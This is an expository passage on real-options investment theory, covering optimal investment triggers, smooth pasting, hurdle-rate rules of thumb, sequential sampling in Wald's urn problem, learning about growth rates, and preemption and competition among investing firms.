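The right-hand side is a year's interest on the option. The term with F″ is the gain from the option's curvature, which was $1 in the example. The term with F′ is the gain from the project's expected growth, which was zero. The curvature term comes from Itô's lemma, a rule for doing calculus with random processes. In ordinary calculus, the square of a very small change is negligible, but the shocks in Brownian motion are so large relative to the time they take that their squares add up, at a rate of σ²V² a year.

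Pindyck solves the equation by guessing that F = aV^β, where a and β are constants. Then VF′ equals βF and V²F″ equals β(β − 1)F, so F cancels and leaves

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0.

One solution for β is negative. It would make the option more and more valuable as the project's value approached zero. That cannot be right, because a worthless project stays worthless in this model. The other solution is

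β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²].

When the project's value rises by 1 percent, the option's value rises by about β percent. In the example, β is 2.

### The two conditions at the trigger

The constant a and the trigger V* are still unknown, and two conditions determine them. Economists call the first one value matching:

F(V*) = V* − I.

When the firm invests, it exchanges its option for a project worth V* that costs I, so the option must be worth V* − I at that point. The firm should keep the option if it is worth more than this, and should have invested already if it is worth less.

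Value matching alone does not determine the trigger, because a firm could commit to investing at any value and work out what its option would be worth under that plan. The other condition, smooth pasting, identifies the best plan:

F′(V*) = 1.

At the optimal trigger, an extra dollar of project value must add exactly a dollar to the value of the option. Suppose the firm plans to build at $150. Its option is then worth V²/450, which rises by only 67 cents per dollar of project value near $150. If the project's value reaches $150 and the firm waits one more day, it gains a dollar for each dollar the value rises but loses only 67 cents for each dollar it falls. A typical daily move at this volatility is about $1.57, so the delay gains the firm 26 cents on average and costs it about half a cent. The firm should therefore wait for a higher value before it builds.

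If the firm plans to build at $300, it waits too long. The option is again worth V²/450, so at a project value of $290 it is worth $187, while building at once would yield $190. The slope of the option's value at the trigger equals 1 only when the trigger is $200, and the firm cannot do better by raising or lowering it.

Samuelson proposed this condition in 1965 and Merton proved it in 1973, but Shackleton and Sødal (2005), in *Smooth pasting as rate of return equalization*, describe it as still somewhat mysterious to economists and practitioners. They interpret it to mean that, at the trigger, the option has the same expected return as the position the firm gets by exercising it. Suppose investors require 8 percent from the project because they dislike risk, while the payout rate stays at 4 percent. If the firm borrows $100 at 4 percent to build a project worth $200, it earns an expected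 $16 a year and pays $4 in interest. The remaining $12 is a 12 percent return on its net $100. The option's value moves by twice the percentage that the project's value does, so investors require the 4 percent interest rate plus twice the project's 4-point risk premium, which is also 12 percent.

If investors required 10 percent from the project instead, both returns would be 16 percent and the trigger would still be $200. Shackleton and Sødal suggest that managers who cannot calculate an option's value could compare the two returns. These managers would also have to check value matching. At a project value of $150, the borrowing firm would earn 16 percent by building, more than the 12 percent on the option, but it would give up an option worth $56 for a gain of $50.

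### The trigger formula

Since β equals VF′/F, and at the trigger F′ is 1 and F is V* − I, we have β = V*/(V* − I). Rearranging gives

V* = βI/(β − 1).

With β equal to 2, the firm should build when the project is worth twice what it costs. We can also write the result in terms of the net cost of a year's delay, δV − rI:

δV* − rI = ½σ²βI.

The right-hand side is the yearly gain from the option's curvature at the trigger, which is the value to the firm of still being able to respond to news. In the example, both sides are $4. Below $200, a year's delay costs less than $4 and the firm should wait.

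The table shows how the trigger changes, with an interest rate of 4 percent throughout. The last column gives the option's value when the project is worth exactly what it costs.

| Payout rate (δ) | Volatility (σ) | Yearly expiry hazard | β | V*/I | Option value per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 0 | 3.37 | 1.42 | 13 cents |
| 4% | 20% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 25 cents |
| 4% | 30% | 0 | 1.57 | 2.76 | 36 cents |
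| 8% | 20% | 0 | 3.56 | 1.39 | 12 cents |
| 4% | 20% | 4% | 2.56 | 1.64 | 18 cents |

These volatilities are not extreme. McDonald and Siegel put the volatility of the whole stock market at 20 percent, and Pindyck considers 20 to 30 percent conservative for many projects. McDonald and Siegel's rule of thumb is that the trigger is twice the cost if the project isn't growing and the variance, σ², equals the interest rate. The second row is an example, because a volatility of 20 percent gives a variance of 0.04, the same as the interest rate.

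Higher volatility makes the option more valuable but also raises the trigger, so firms can become more valuable while investing less. Pindyck thinks this explains why oil companies in the mid-1980s, after oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict, paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing oil fields.

A 4 percent expiry hazard lowers the trigger less than a 4-point increase in the payout rate does, because the hazard's cost depends on V − I rather than all of V.

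A firm that follows the formula may never invest. A project worth $100 with no expected growth has a one-in-two chance of ever reaching $200, the same as the chance of doubling your money in a fair game before going broke. The option is worth $25 even though half of the firms that hold one will never use it.

### Growth without uncertainty

Uncertainty is not the only reason for a trigger above cost. Suppose the volatility is zero, the interest rate is 4 percent, and the project's value grows by exactly 2 percent a year, so δ is 2 percent. The right-hand side of the last equation disappears, and the trigger is

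V* = rI/δ,

or $200 for a project that costs $100. If the project is worth $100 today, the firm should wait almost 35 years. The $100 gain it makes then has a present value of $25, while building today would gain it nothing. At any value below $200, the firm saves more in interest on its $100 than it loses in payout.

The usual NPV rule is valid when the variance is zero, as McDonald and Siegel write, but only if the project grows slowly enough for the payout rate to be at least as high as the interest rate. In the growing project, adding 20 percent volatility raises the trigger from $200 to $341, so only part of the premium over cost comes from the value of waiting for information.

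### Which discount rate to use

The calculation so far assumed that investors are indifferent to risk. Pindyck shows that the same equation for F holds without that assumption if some traded asset, or a mix of assets that the investor keeps adjusting, moves exactly in line with the project's value. Economists call this condition spanning. The argument is the same as for the widget firm's option, which was valued with 8.5 borrowed widgets, except that the investor now borrows F′ units of the asset, pays δV a year on each, and keeps adjusting the amount because F′ changes with V. Under spanning, investors' attitudes to risk don't affect the result, and expected growth affects the trigger only through δ.

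If there is no such asset, the firm can use dynamic programming, which means choosing the rule that maximizes the expected discounted gain from investing. This gives the same equation with the firm's own discount rate, ρ, in place of r, and with δ equal to ρ − α. However, the firm has no theoretical way to determine the correct ρ without making strong assumptions about the preferences of its managers or investors.

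The choice can change the trigger considerably. Take a project that costs $100, with a riskless rate of 4 percent, a required return of 8 percent, expected growth of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent. The option-pricing method gives a trigger of $200. A firm that uses dynamic programming with the project's own 8 percent rate gets $278. That rate is too low because the option is twice as sensitive to the shocks as the project is. With a rate of 12 percent, dynamic programming also gives $200.

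McDonald and Siegel show that the correct rate is a weighted average of the required returns on the project and on the money that pays for it. Here the weights are 2 and −1, so the rate is 2 × 8 − 4, or 12 percent. They also find that risk aversion can reverse the effect of volatility on the option's value. If the project tends to do well when the stock market does, higher volatility makes investors require a higher return. If growth is unchanged, the payout rate rises too, which can reduce the option's value by more than the volatility adds. Pindyck holds the payout rate fixed, so in his result volatility always makes the option more valuable.

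### The trigger as a markup

There is another way to reach the formula, which doesn't need smooth pasting. Suppose a project is worth V₀ today and the firm will invest when it first reaches V. Nobody knows how long that will take, but the expected present value of a dollar received at that moment is (V₀/V)^β. The plan is therefore worth

(V − I) × (V₀/V)^β.

*A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment* (Dixit, Pindyck and Sødal, 1997) compares this to a shop's profit, which is its margin per item multiplied by the number of items sold. A higher price increases the margin but reduces sales. Likewise, a higher trigger increases the gain from investing, V − I, but reduces the discount factor because the firm will probably have to wait longer.

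If a 1 percent price rise loses the shop 2 percent of its sales, its elasticity of demand is 2. A shop like this that buys an item for $100 should sell it for $200. For the investing firm, β is the elasticity, and the best trigger satisfies the same formula as the best price:

(V* − I)/V* = 1/β.

With β equal to 2, raising the trigger by 1 percent reduces the discount factor by about 2 percent. At a trigger of $150, it increases the gain by 3 percent, from $50 to $51.50, so the firm should raise the trigger. At $300, it increases the gain by only 1.5 percent, so the trigger is too high. At $200, the two effects are equal, so this is the best trigger.

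The starting value V₀ doesn't affect the trigger. If a project starts at $100 and the firm reconsiders its plan when the value reaches $150, the trigger is still $200. Maoz criticized explaining this result as a trade-off between a larger gain and an earlier one, but his objection doesn't change the formula.

The analogy extends to advertising. A pharmaceutical company can advertise a new drug to doctors before it builds the plant, which makes the project's value grow faster. Dixit and colleagues find that the company should decide how much to spend as a shop does, by comparing how strongly sales respond to advertising and to price. If the project has already reached the trigger, the company should spend nothing on advertising to speed up growth.

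The markup formula also works when value doesn't follow geometric Brownian motion, although the elasticity may then depend on the trigger. Suppose a project costs $100 and its value tends to return to a normal level of $100, perhaps because high profits attract competitors. In one of Dixit and colleagues' examples, the discount rate is 5 percent and the volatility is 20 percent. Without the tendency to return to normal, the elasticity is 2.16 at every value and the trigger is $186. With that tendency, the elasticity at $200 is 8.54, because a project at twice its normal value is much more likely to fall than to keep rising. Solving the markup formula for this case gives a trigger of about $146. A firm that ignored the tendency would wait for the value to reach $186, which might not happen for a long time.

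A lower limit on the project's value also changes the trigger. Saphores (2002), in *Barriers and Optimal Investment*, shows that the standard formula sets the trigger too high if the value can get stuck at that limit, since the firm may lose its opportunity while it waits, and too low if the value always recovers from it, since the firm then has some protection against bad news. McDonald and Siegel note that more volatility can even make the option less valuable if the project is close enough to a level from which it cannot recover.

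### The cost of a wrong trigger

The expression for the value of a plan also gives a firm's loss from using the wrong trigger. The next table shows this loss for a project that is worth $100 and costs $100, with β equal to 2. The best plan is worth $25.

| Firm invests when the project is worth | Value of the plan | Share of the best plan's value |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0 | 0% |
| $125 | $16.00 | 64% |
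| $150 | $22.22 | 89% |
| $200 | $25.00 | 100% |
| $300 | $22.22 | 89% |
| $400 | $18.75 | 75% |
| $500 | $16.00 | 64% |

The usual NPV rule is the worst choice in the table, because a firm that invests as soon as the project is worth its cost gains nothing. Setting the trigger too low costs more than setting it too high by the same amount. A trigger $50 below the best one loses as much as a trigger $100 above it, and a trigger of $125 is as bad as one of $500.

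These figures are averages over everything that might happen to a project that starts at $100. Delay can still be expensive once the project has passed the trigger. If the project is already worth $300, investing now gains the firm $200, while waiting until it is worth $400 reduces the value of the firm's position to $169.

McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, finds the same asymmetry for other values of β. The more valuable an option is, the less precise its owner has to be. When the option is worth 38 cents per dollar of project cost, any trigger between 1.91 and 5.52 times the cost preserves at least 90 percent of its value. When it is worth 10 cents, the range is 1.19 to 1.53. McDonald warns that the ranges would be narrower for a project whose value tends to return to its normal level.

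### Hurdle rates and other rules of thumb

These results may explain why firms get by without calculating triggers. Many firms invest only if a project's internal rate of return, the discount rate at which its NPV would be zero, is higher than a hurdle rate. The hurdle is often well above the return investors require. McDonald cites a 1987 survey by Summers in which 23 percent of firms used discount rates above 19 percent, and 94 percent used the same rate for all projects, regardless of risk. Finance textbooks advise against both practices.

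A high hurdle rate makes a firm wait, much as a trigger does. Suppose a project costs $100, investors require a 12 percent return, and the project's income has no expected growth. A firm with a 20 percent hurdle rate will invest when the income reaches $20 a year. The project is then worth $20/0.12, or $167, so the hurdle rate is equivalent to a trigger of 1.67 times the cost. If the volatility is 40 percent and the riskless rate is 8 percent, the best trigger is $200, but the 20 percent rule still gives the firm 96 percent of the option's value.

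McDonald tests this rule on projects with different required returns and compares it with a profitability index, under which the firm invests when the project is worth a fixed multiple of its cost. The table uses a multiple of 1.5, a volatility of 30 percent, a riskless rate of 8 percent, no expected growth and a cost of $100.

| Required return | Best trigger | Trigger implied by a 20% hurdle rate | Option value kept with the hurdle rate | Option value kept with a $150 trigger |
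|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $208 | $250 | 97% | 87% |
| 12% | $163 | $167 | 99.9% | 98% |
| 16% | $143 | $125 | 91% | 99% |
| 20% | $132 | $100 | 0% | 93% |

A single hurdle rate suits quite different projects because both the trigger it implies and the best trigger fall as the required return rises. The rule fails completely when investors require 20 percent, because the hurdle then equals the required return and the rule becomes the NPV rule. It also does badly when volatility is low, because the firm waits too long for an option that is worth little. A firm could avoid some of these errors by using whichever of the two rules gives the higher trigger. In McDonald's tests, this combination kept at least 85 percent of the option's value except when volatility was 20 percent.

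The rules still work under some changes to the model. Being able to recover half the cost of a failed project makes little difference, because once a project's value has reached a high trigger, it is unlikely to fall far enough for the owner to scrap the project. The risk that the opportunity will disappear matters more, because managers who leave it out of the hurdle rate may wait when they should act.

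McDonald's calculations show that hurdle rates could work well, but not that firms use them for this reason. McDonald suggests that managers copy practices that seem to succeed elsewhere, so a good rule could spread without anyone knowing the theory behind it. A firm could also have a high hurdle rate for an unrelated reason, such as a shortage of money or distrust of optimistic forecasts.

### Testing the inputs

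A firm that calculates its trigger has to estimate the volatility and the payout rate, and some errors are worse than others. If the true volatility is 20 percent and the true payout rate is 8 percent, the best trigger for a project that costs $100 is $139.

| What the firm believes | Trigger it uses | Option value kept |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility 20%, payout rate 8% (correct) | $139 | 100% |
| Volatility 30%, payout rate 8% | $178 | 83% |
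| Volatility 20%, payout rate 4% | $200 | 70% |
| Volatility 30%, payout rate 4% | $276 | 39% |

Together, the two errors cost the firm 61 percent of the option's value, more than the sum of the 17 and 30 percent they cost separately. An analyst who changed one input at a time, resetting each before changing the next, would never see the result in the last row.

Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, reviewed 131 journal articles that apply real options models and mention sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's results depend on its inputs. Of these articles, 66 percent varied one input at a time and 22 percent varied two together. Two thirds tested two to five inputs. Only four articles used global methods, which vary all the inputs at once and measure how much of the variation in the result comes from each input and from their combinations.

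The review covers published models, so it is only indirect evidence of what analysts inside firms do. It probably makes the research literature look better than it is, because Kozlova and Yeomans selected articles that mention sensitivity analysis in the title, abstract or keywords, and most real options papers do not. They recommend that researchers run each model thousands of times, drawing the volatility, growth rate, costs and other inputs at random from plausible ranges. Free software for analyzing the results exists in several programming languages.

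## Deciding when to stop gathering information

The trigger formula assumes that the firm knows its project's current value, growth rate and volatility, and is unsure only about how the value will move. Often the firm is also unsure about a fixed fact, such as how much oil lies under a field. It can collect evidence about that fact, but has to decide how much is enough.

### Moving values and fixed facts

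The economist Murto contrasts the two cases in work on "learning options", which are chances to pay for information before investing.

If the price of widgets changes every year, a firm that has watched it for ten years knows today's price but is as unsure about the next ten years as it was about the first ten. The amount of oil under a field, by contrast, doesn't change, so with enough evidence the firm can remove almost all of its uncertainty. What a person wants from an AI assistant is often fixed too, so the assistant can learn it by gathering evidence.

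When a firm is learning about a fixed fact, its stopping rule should be based on how confident it is, because its confidence is what changes as it learns. Confidence behaves like a price with no expected growth. If the firm is 60 percent sure today, the average of what it might believe tomorrow must also be 60 percent, because if it expected to become surer, it should already be surer.

Doubt is a reason to wait only if new evidence will arrive in the meantime. If nobody is drilling test wells, a firm that is 60 percent sure of finding enough oil will be no surer in a year, and will face the same choice after losing a year's profit.

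### Wald's problem

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when someone testing two hypotheses should stop collecting data. The rule is to make another observation if the expected gain from it exceeds its cost. That gain includes the value of being able to continue afterwards. If G(p) is the expected payoff from acting at confidence p, c is the cost of an observation and p′ is the confidence after it, the value W of the best plan is

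W(p) = max{G(p), E[W(p′)] − c}.

W appears on both sides because the observer faces the same choice again after each observation.

Descamps, Massoni and Page studied this decision with a laboratory game in *Learning to hesitate*. A computer picks one of two urns with equal probability. One holds six white balls and four black, and the other holds four white and six black. The player can pay to see a ball from the chosen urn, and can keep paying to see more before guessing which urn it is. Each ball goes back into the urn after it is seen. A correct guess pays $20 and a wrong one pays nothing.

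Each black ball multiplies the odds on the mostly black urn by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each white ball divides them by 1.5. Balls of opposite colors cancel out, so only the lead of one color over the other matters. Twelve black balls and ten white are as informative as two black and none white. With a lead of k, the player's confidence is

1.5^k / (1.5^k + 1),

which is 60 percent for a lead of one and 69 percent for a lead of two.

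Suppose each ball costs $0.50 and the player has a lead of one, so a guess is worth $12. The next ball has a 52 percent chance of extending the lead to two, where a guess is worth $13.85, and a 48 percent chance of cancelling it, where a guess is worth $10, so the average is still $12. If this were the last ball available, buying it would waste 50 cents, because neither color would give the player a reason to change the guess.

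But a player whose lead has been cancelled doesn't have to guess. Another ball will restore a lead of one, for one color or the other. If the player plans to stop at a lead of two, and W₀ and W₁ are the values of the plan at leads of zero and one, then

W₀ = W₁ − $0.50

W₁ = 0.52 × $13.85 + 0.48 × W₀ − $0.50.

The solution is W₀ = $11.92 and W₁ = $12.42. At a lead of one, continuing is therefore better than guessing, which is worth $12, and all of that advantage comes from the option to draw again.

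At a lead of two, a guess is worth $13.85. The next ball has a 54 percent chance of extending the lead to three, where a guess is worth $15.43, and otherwise returns the player to a position worth $12.42. Drawing it is worth an average of $13.54 after subtracting the ball's price, so the player should stop and guess.

The table gives the average net payoff from stopping at each lead, with no limit on the number of balls. Each ball moves the lead toward the correct color by 0.2 on average (0.6 − 0.4), so the average number of draws is the average final lead in the correct color divided by 0.2. A player who stops at a lead of two finishes two ahead in the correct color 69 percent of the time and two behind otherwise. The average final lead is therefore 0.77, which takes an average of 3.8 draws.

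| Stop at a lead of | Confidence | Average draws | Payoff at $0.10 a ball | At $0.50 | At $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | 60% | 1.0 | $11.90 | $11.50 | **$11.00** |
| 2 | 69% | 3.8 | $13.46 | **$11.92** | $10.00 |
| 3 | 77% | 8.1 | $14.61 | $11.36 | $7.29 |
| 4 | 84% | 13.4 | $15.36 | $10.00 | $3.30 |
| 5 | 88% | 19.2 | $15.75 | $8.08 | −$1.51 |
| 6 | 92% | 25.2 | **$15.87** | $5.81 | −$6.77 |
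| 7 | 94% | 31.1 | $15.78 | $3.33 | −$12.24 |

Descamps and colleagues give the best leads as five, two and one for the three costs. The table agrees at $0.50 and $1, but at $0.10 a lead of six is 12 cents better than five. The experiment allowed 100 draws at that cost, too many for the limit to explain the difference. As players get close to a limit they should accept a smaller lead, since they have fewer chances left to use what they learn. (The actual participants drew too few balls when they were cheap and too many when they were expensive.)

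Deciding after each ball whether to stop is more efficient than fixing the number of balls in advance. A player who always draws five balls and goes with the majority is right 68 percent of the time. A player who stops at a lead of two is right 69 percent of the time and draws fewer than four balls on average. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates as this stopping rule needs fewer observations on average.

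These payoffs are plain averages, so they suit a player who is indifferent to risk. In Descamps and colleagues' simulations, the best number of draws first falls and then rises as the player becomes more averse to risk. Drawing another ball makes a wrong guess less likely, but paying for it leaves the player with less money if the guess is still wrong.

The player also knows that the urns are equally likely. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (2022) instead considers people who have only a range of probabilities in mind and judge each plan by the probability that makes it look worst. When they are moderately uncertain about the probabilities, they tend to collect more evidence than someone with a single probability would. When they are very uncertain, they may stop too early to keep themselves from collecting too much later.

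In the urn game, the player should wait in the middle, where neither guess is much better than the other. *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003) shows that waiting in the middle can also be best when a price moves and there is no hidden fact to learn. In its example, an investor can build a small gas plant or a larger nuclear one. At the electricity price where the two are equally attractive, the investor should build neither. If the price rises far enough, the investor should build the nuclear plant, and if it falls far enough, the gas plant. A fall in the price can therefore trigger investment, which could not happen under a rule with a single trigger.

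### Learning the growth rate while waiting

A firm may know what its project is worth without knowing how fast that value tends to grow. *Investment timing under incomplete information* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2005) added learning about the growth rate to the investment problem. Each change in the project's value alters what the firm would get by investing and is also evidence about the growth rate.

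Suppose a project costs $100, the interest rate is 5 percent and the volatility of the project's value is 10 percent. The value is expected to either grow 3 percent a year or shrink 5 percent, and the firm doesn't know which. If it knew, it would invest once the value reached $288 in the first case and $109 in the second, because there is little to gain by waiting when the value is expected to fall. Since it doesn't know, its trigger depends on how confident it is of growth, rising from $109 to $288 as it becomes surer.

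The firm updates its confidence much as the urn player does. If the two possible growth rates are μ₁ (the higher) and μ₀, and the project's value goes from V₀ to V in t years, the firm should multiply its odds on the higher rate by

[(V/V₀) × e^((σ² − μ₁ − μ₀)t/2)]^((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²).

Two hypothetical firms each have a project worth $130, and both started out 50 percent sure of growth. The first saw the value rise from $100 over two years, so it is now 91 percent sure of growth and should wait. The second saw the value fall from $160 over three years and has only just obtained the right to invest. It is now 21 percent sure of growth and has much less reason to wait. Décamps and colleagues call the best strategy path-dependent because today's value alone doesn't determine whether to invest.

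Higher volatility makes the option more valuable in the usual way, but here it also makes the growth rate harder to infer, since a rise in value is weaker evidence of growth when the value fluctuates more. Décamps and colleagues found that higher volatility does not always make this option more valuable.

A firm cannot calculate a project's value from its current profit alone because it also needs to know the growth rate. In the example, a dollar of yearly profit is worth $50 if profits will grow at 3 percent and $10 if they will shrink at 5 percent. Gierens and Neumann (2025) show in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability* that the profit at which a firm should invest falls as the firm becomes surer of growth. They also derive a formula for the lowest this profit threshold can be, which gives these figures for the example.

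| Confidence that profits will grow | Yearly profit at which to invest |
|---|---|
| 0% | $10.92 |
| 25% | at least $10.53 |
| 50% | at least $9.91 |
| 75% | at least $8.74 |
| 90% | at least $7.38 |
| 100% | $5.77 |

This is consistent with a trigger value that rises with confidence. A profit of $10.92 that will shrink is worth $109, and a profit of $5.77 that will grow is worth $288.

A firm that is 50 percent sure might use the average growth rate, −1 percent, and invest at a profit of $7.50. It would be repeating Henry's mistake and investing too early. Even at 90 percent confidence, the trigger is much closer to the middle of the range than to $5.77, because a wrong guess about growth is so expensive.

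In Gierens and Neumann's numerical tests, firms that learn faster should wait in more situations, because they learn more from each month of waiting. Being told the growth rate at once was generally worth less than 10 percent of the investment's cost, and it was worth least to the firms that could learn the rate quickly. It was worth nothing when profit was above $10.92, because the firm would invest whatever the growth rate.

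Uncertainty about growth does not always favor waiting, however. In *Comment on Investment Timing Under Incomplete Information*, Klein (2009) attributes two conclusions to Décamps and colleagues: that a firm is always better off with an uncertain growth rate than with a known rate equal to its average, and that this uncertainty always delays investment. Klein gave a numerical example in which both conclusions fail. In an erratum printed directly after the comment, Décamps and colleagues (2009) acknowledged a mistake in one of their proofs.

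Klein explains that learning and uncertainty have separate effects, and that the original conclusions hold only if the effect of learning is larger. Uncertainty alone can make waiting less attractive. Suppose, for example, that the firm plans to invest when its project's value has risen by 10 percent. If growth is certain to be −1 percent a year, a dollar received when the firm invests is worth 62 cents today. If growth is equally likely to be 3 or −5 percent, that dollar is worth either 86 or 32 cents, an average of 59 cents. A firm that cannot use what it learns would therefore be worse off with the uncertain growth rate.

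### Learning by investing

Sometimes the only way to learn is to invest, as with exploratory drilling for oil. A company's accounts may reveal little about its unpatented know-how or the quality of its staff. *Learning from the past in an irreversible investment problem* (Tolonen-Weckström, 2026) models an investor who buys a project in equal parts and sees more of its past records with each purchase.

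An invented example shows why this can justify an early purchase. A business will either earn its buyer $100 or lose $100, and the buyer thinks the chance of a gain is 40 percent. Buying the whole business would lose $20 on average. Buying a tenth would lose only $2 on average, and if the records then reveal whether the business will make a gain, the buyer can buy the rest if it will and decline if it won't. That option is worth 40 percent of $90, or $36. If the buyer could learn little from outside, buying the first tenth at once would be worthwhile, even though the NPV of that tenth alone is negative.

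In Tolonen-Weckström's model, the records are only partly informative, and the investor can also learn from public evidence while waiting. The model is solved backward from the last part. The investor can't use anything learned from buying that part in a later purchase, so the decision to buy it depends only on confidence, the discount rate and how fast public evidence arrives. Each earlier part is worth its expected profit plus the value of being able to buy the remaining parts after seeing the new records.

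Tolonen-Weckström proves that each stage has a single level of confidence at which to buy the next part. If disappointing records push the investor's confidence below the next level, the investor goes back to watching from outside. The model assumes that every purchase reveals the same amount of information, and Tolonen-Weckström notes that the rule could behave less intuitively if some purchases revealed more than others.

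### A bad event at an unknown date

In *Real Options with Unknown-Date Events*, Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda consider a firm that can launch a product in a growing market. The firm knows that the market will start to decline, perhaps because a substitute appears, but not when. Unlike an expiry hazard, this decline hurts a firm that has already launched, so it is a reason to wait.

In their example, launching costs $7,000. The yearly profit starts at $625, grows at 5 percent until the decline begins, and then shrinks at 5 percent. The interest rate is also 5 percent. If the decline began right after a launch today, the profits would have a present value of only $6,250, and the firm would lose $750. A firm that is still waiting when an early decline begins can avoid that loss by not launching.

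A year's delay costs about $275, which is the $625 profit minus $350 in interest. The firm should therefore wait only if the decline is starting at a rate above 275/750, or 37 percent a year. After six months of growth, delay costs more and the possible loss is smaller, so the rate must exceed 49 percent to justify waiting.

This is Bernanke's bad news principle, but here more risk need not mean more delay. The decision to wait depends on the chance that the decline is about to begin, and making its date more uncertain can lower that chance. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda keep the average date two years away and raise its variance from 5 to 40. The chance that the decline begins in the first ten weeks rises from 14 percent to two-thirds, but if it doesn't begin then, it may be many years away. A firm that sees the market still growing after a few months can infer that the decline is probably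 distant, and launch.

They report that the best launch date moves from seven months to less than two and a half. Solving their launch condition with the same inputs moves it only from seven months to just over six. An intermediate variance of 8 gives a slightly later launch than a variance of 5, so in this example more risk can either delay the launch or bring it forward.

Continued growth is informative only if the hazard of decline changes over time. With a constant hazard, a market that has grown for a year is as likely to start declining next month as it was in its first month. The firm may still have reason to wait, since it would see a decline if one began, but it learns nothing about future declines from a month without one.

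## Adjusting for rivals, deadlines, building time and staged commitment

The trigger formula applies to a firm that has no rivals and no deadline, builds instantly and all at once, never closes what it builds, and knows the probabilities of future outcomes. Few firms meet all these conditions, and relaxing any of them changes when a firm should act.

### Racing to be first

Suppose two firms could each build the project that costs $100 and has a trigger of $200, but only the first to build gets anything. If one firm plans to wait for $200, the other can build at $199 and take the whole $99 gain. The first firm would then do better to build at $198. The firms keep undercutting each other until they would build at about $100, where the NPV is zero and the option to wait is worthless.

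A firm could allow for rivals roughly by raising the payout rate or adding an expiry hazard. Both lower the trigger, but *Strategic investment under uncertainty* points out that this approach doesn't explain what drives the rivals to enter. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, work that out for investors who know their own costs but not each other's. If an investor with cost C plans to invest when the project's value rises from V₀ to V, the plan is worth

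(V − C) × (V₀/V)^β × (the chance that no rival invests first).

The first two factors are the same as for a firm without rivals. The third is a reason for the investor to choose a lower trigger, because a rival with a lower cost may be planning to invest sooner.

In their example, three investors each have a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 80 points. The project can also vanish at any moment. The chance of this every fifth of a second is 0.7 percent in a "fast" version and 0.3 percent in a "slow" version, where the project's value also grows more slowly. The table shows the best triggers, with those for three investors calculated from Anderson and colleagues' equation.

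| Investor's cost | Trigger alone, fast version | Trigger alone, slow version | Trigger with two rivals, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 90 | about 58 |
| 65 | 97.5 | 117 | about 70 |
| 80 | 120 | 144 | 80 |

An investor with the highest possible cost can't add a markup, because any rival could profitably invest first. When an investor has rivals, its trigger depends mainly on what their costs might be and hardly at all on the version of the game, which matters a great deal to an investor who is alone.

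Anderson and colleagues tested this with 72 students, who played ten rounds alone, 25 rounds in groups of three, and ten more alone. In the first ten rounds, the median value at which students invested was about 80 points in the fast version and 87 in the slow one. With rivals, the median was 66 or 67 in both versions. The student with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the time. When the student with the middle cost won instead, that student's cost was usually only two or three points above the lowest.

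The theory predicts that the markup over cost shrinks by about one point for every three points of extra cost, but the students seem to have added about the same markup whatever their cost. In simulations, the best constant markup earned nearly as much as the full strategy, falling short by less than a cent a round.

### Rivals in the same industry

Usually all competitors can build, not just one, but each new factory lowers the price for everyone. Grenadier found that this kind of competition also erodes the value of waiting, until firms invest at an NPV close to zero.

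A lone producer holds back partly because extra output lowers the price of everything it already sells. With more producers, each bears a smaller share of that loss, and if one holds back, the others will expand anyway. Suppose customers buy 2 percent less when the price rises by 1 percent. In a model like Grenadier's, a lone producer should wait to add a unit of capacity until the unit is worth twice its cost, after allowing for the effect of later expansion on the price. The threshold falls to 1.33 times the cost for each of two equal producers, and to 1.05 times for each of ten.

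This seems to conflict with *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium* (Leahy, 1993), which shows that a competitive firm may be able to use the same rule as a firm whose rivals will never enter. An example shows how both can be right. A factory costs $100 and makes one widget a year at no running cost. The interest rate is 4 percent. The widget price has a volatility of 20 percent and, without new entry, no expected growth.

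With no rivals, the factory would be worth 25 times the yearly price. The firm should build when the price reaches $8, which makes the factory worth $200. In a competitive industry, other firms will also build at $8, and their output will stop the price from rising further. Because the price can then fall below $8 but never exceed it, the factory is worth only $100, which is what it costs to build. The NPV is zero, as Grenadier found, but the price is still twice the $4 that would cover the interest on the cost.

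A firm that ignored its rivals would overestimate the value of the factory by $100. It would also overestimate the value of its option to build by $100, because that option is worth nothing in a competitive industry. The two mistakes cancel, so the firm builds at the right price.

*Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution* (Caballero and Pindyck, 1992) traces the high entry price to an effect like Bernanke's bad news principle. A fall in demand lowers the price, but a rise in demand attracts new firms, which limit the price increase. In the model, only uncertainty shared by the whole industry has this effect. A firm that doesn't know whether its own factory will be unusually productive has no extra reason to wait, because that factory's high productivity wouldn't attract rivals.

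Novy-Marx (2007), in *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, shows that the option to wait can keep its value even among many competitors if they differ enough. Novy-Marx's 2003 draft gives the example of the owner of an empty city lot who is considering a thirty-story office tower. The owner of the fifteen-story apartment block next door could build one too, but would first have to demolish a building that earns rent. If a tower costs $100 million and the apartments are worth $60 million, the neighbor would lose money on any tower worth less than $160 million. The owner of the empty lot therefore has less competition and can wait.

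Suppose the interest rate is 4 percent, and demand for space has 20 percent volatility and no expected growth. Customers buy 1 percent less space when rents rise by 1 percent, and doubling the size of a building quadruples its cost. Novy-Marx's formulas imply that owners should rebuild only when each dollar of construction adds at least $1.33 to the present value of their rents, after allowing for what competitors will build. Just before an owner rebuilds, the option to do so accounts for a third of the property's value.

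Novy-Marx even finds that competitive firms should wait longer than the standard formula suggests, but this result depends on the comparison. Earlier studies compared competitive firms with a monopolist that accounts for its own effect on prices. Novy-Marx compares them with a firm facing a random price that has the same long-run growth and volatility but doesn't respond to new construction.

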